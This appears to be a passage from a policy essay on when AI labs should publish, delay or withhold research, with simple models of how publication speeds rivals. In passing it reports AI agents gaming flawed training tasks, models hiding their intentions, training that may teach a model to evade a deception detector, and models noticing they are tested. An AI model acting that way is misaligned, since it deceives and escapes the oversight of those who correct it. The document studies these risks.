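If a rival would discover a method on its own in *T* months, publishing it after *D* months speeds the rival up by at most

max(0, T − D)

months. A lab that waits four months to publish something a rival would have found in six therefore saves it two months at most. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American labs. A delay of a little over a year might therefore make many methods nearly harmless to publish, though a rare insight could take much longer to rediscover.

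Delaying publication works well for historical data, such as the loss values of obsolete models, but poorly for forecasts. METR's assessment of bottlenecks covered the next 12 months, so publishing the evidence after 13 months would be too late for anyone deciding whether to slow down now. A lab could set a publication date when it makes each redaction and publicly justify any extension, which would at least prevent information from being withheld permanently for a temporary reason.

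#### Results without methods

Publishing only results works best when labs measure them the same way, as Microsoft and OpenAI did. Otherwise a lab can choose a flattering measure, and outsiders can't compare its results with other labs'.

Results alone also leave some questions unanswered. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates. A reader who knows only that progress doubled can't tell whether the cause was a one-off improvement or something that will continue. An evaluator with full access could publish a probability for each, which would reveal less than publishing the evidence. Readers would still depend on the evaluator's judgment, but they could check its predictions once the outcomes were known.

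### Safety research that also improves models

Some research can improve both safety and capabilities. Interpretability, for example, can help developers detect deception in a model, but it can also help them find out why the model makes mistakes and train a better one. Keeping such work secret deprives careless rivals of a possible safeguard, but if a lab publishes it, they may use only the part that makes their models more capable.

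The earlier example of the race to the top gives a way to weigh this. Suppose a rival's system will be in use for ten months before adequate protections exist, and half the possible harm gets past its safeguards. A new technique would cut that share to 40% if the rival used it for safety, which it will do with probability *q*. The rival will use the technique to improve its models in any case, and so finish *a* months sooner. Publishing lowers the expected harm if

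(10 + a)(0.50 − 0.10q) < 10 × 0.50

If the technique speeds the rival up by about six days (a = 0.2), a 10% chance that the rival uses it safely is enough for publishing to lower the expected harm. If it saves the rival a month, the chance has to be above 45%. If it saves three months, publishing raises the expected harm even if the rival is certain to use the technique safely. These numbers are invented, but the right choice depends on how much a technique speeds up the rival, so a lab shouldn't have one rule for everything it calls safety research.

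Careless rivals are most likely to become safer when their customers also want the safe behaviour. Kaplan warned that flawed practice tasks in reinforcement learning can lead agents to chase scores instead of doing the work. Fixing those tasks produces a model that cheats less and is more useful, so even a developer that cares little about safety has a commercial reason to do it. The fix could also speed up that developer's progress, so a lab deciding whether to publish it has to weigh the safety benefit against the acceleration.

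Research is more likely to speed up rivals without making them safer when using it for safety would require a sacrifice. An interpretability tool might reveal that a model is hiding its intentions, but this prevents harm only if the developer is willing to delay or retrain the model. A careless developer could ignore the warning and use the same tool to choose better training data. It could also train the model until the tool no longer detected a problem, which might only teach the model to hide its intentions better.

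Even a safety finding can encourage faster development. Kaplan reported that automated measures of misalignment fell across Anthropic's recent models as they got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He cautioned that the models have also become more aware of being tested, which makes the trend harder to interpret. A developer could still take the scores as a reason to train a larger model. Omitting the caution would make the finding more misleading and probably more dangerous.

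A lab can often publish the safety part of its research and withhold the part that would speed up rivals. For example, it could release a test for deception, with its known failures and the evidence that it works, but keep back the training improvements it found along the way. Independent researchers could then run the test on open-weight models without asking the developers. They couldn't force a careless developer to fix what they found, but they could warn the people using its models. The lab could offer the training improvements to developers who let an outside evaluator confirm that they use them for safety. If the safety benefit depends on the same training change that would help rivals most, the lab can't separate the two and has to estimate how likely those rivals are to use the change well.
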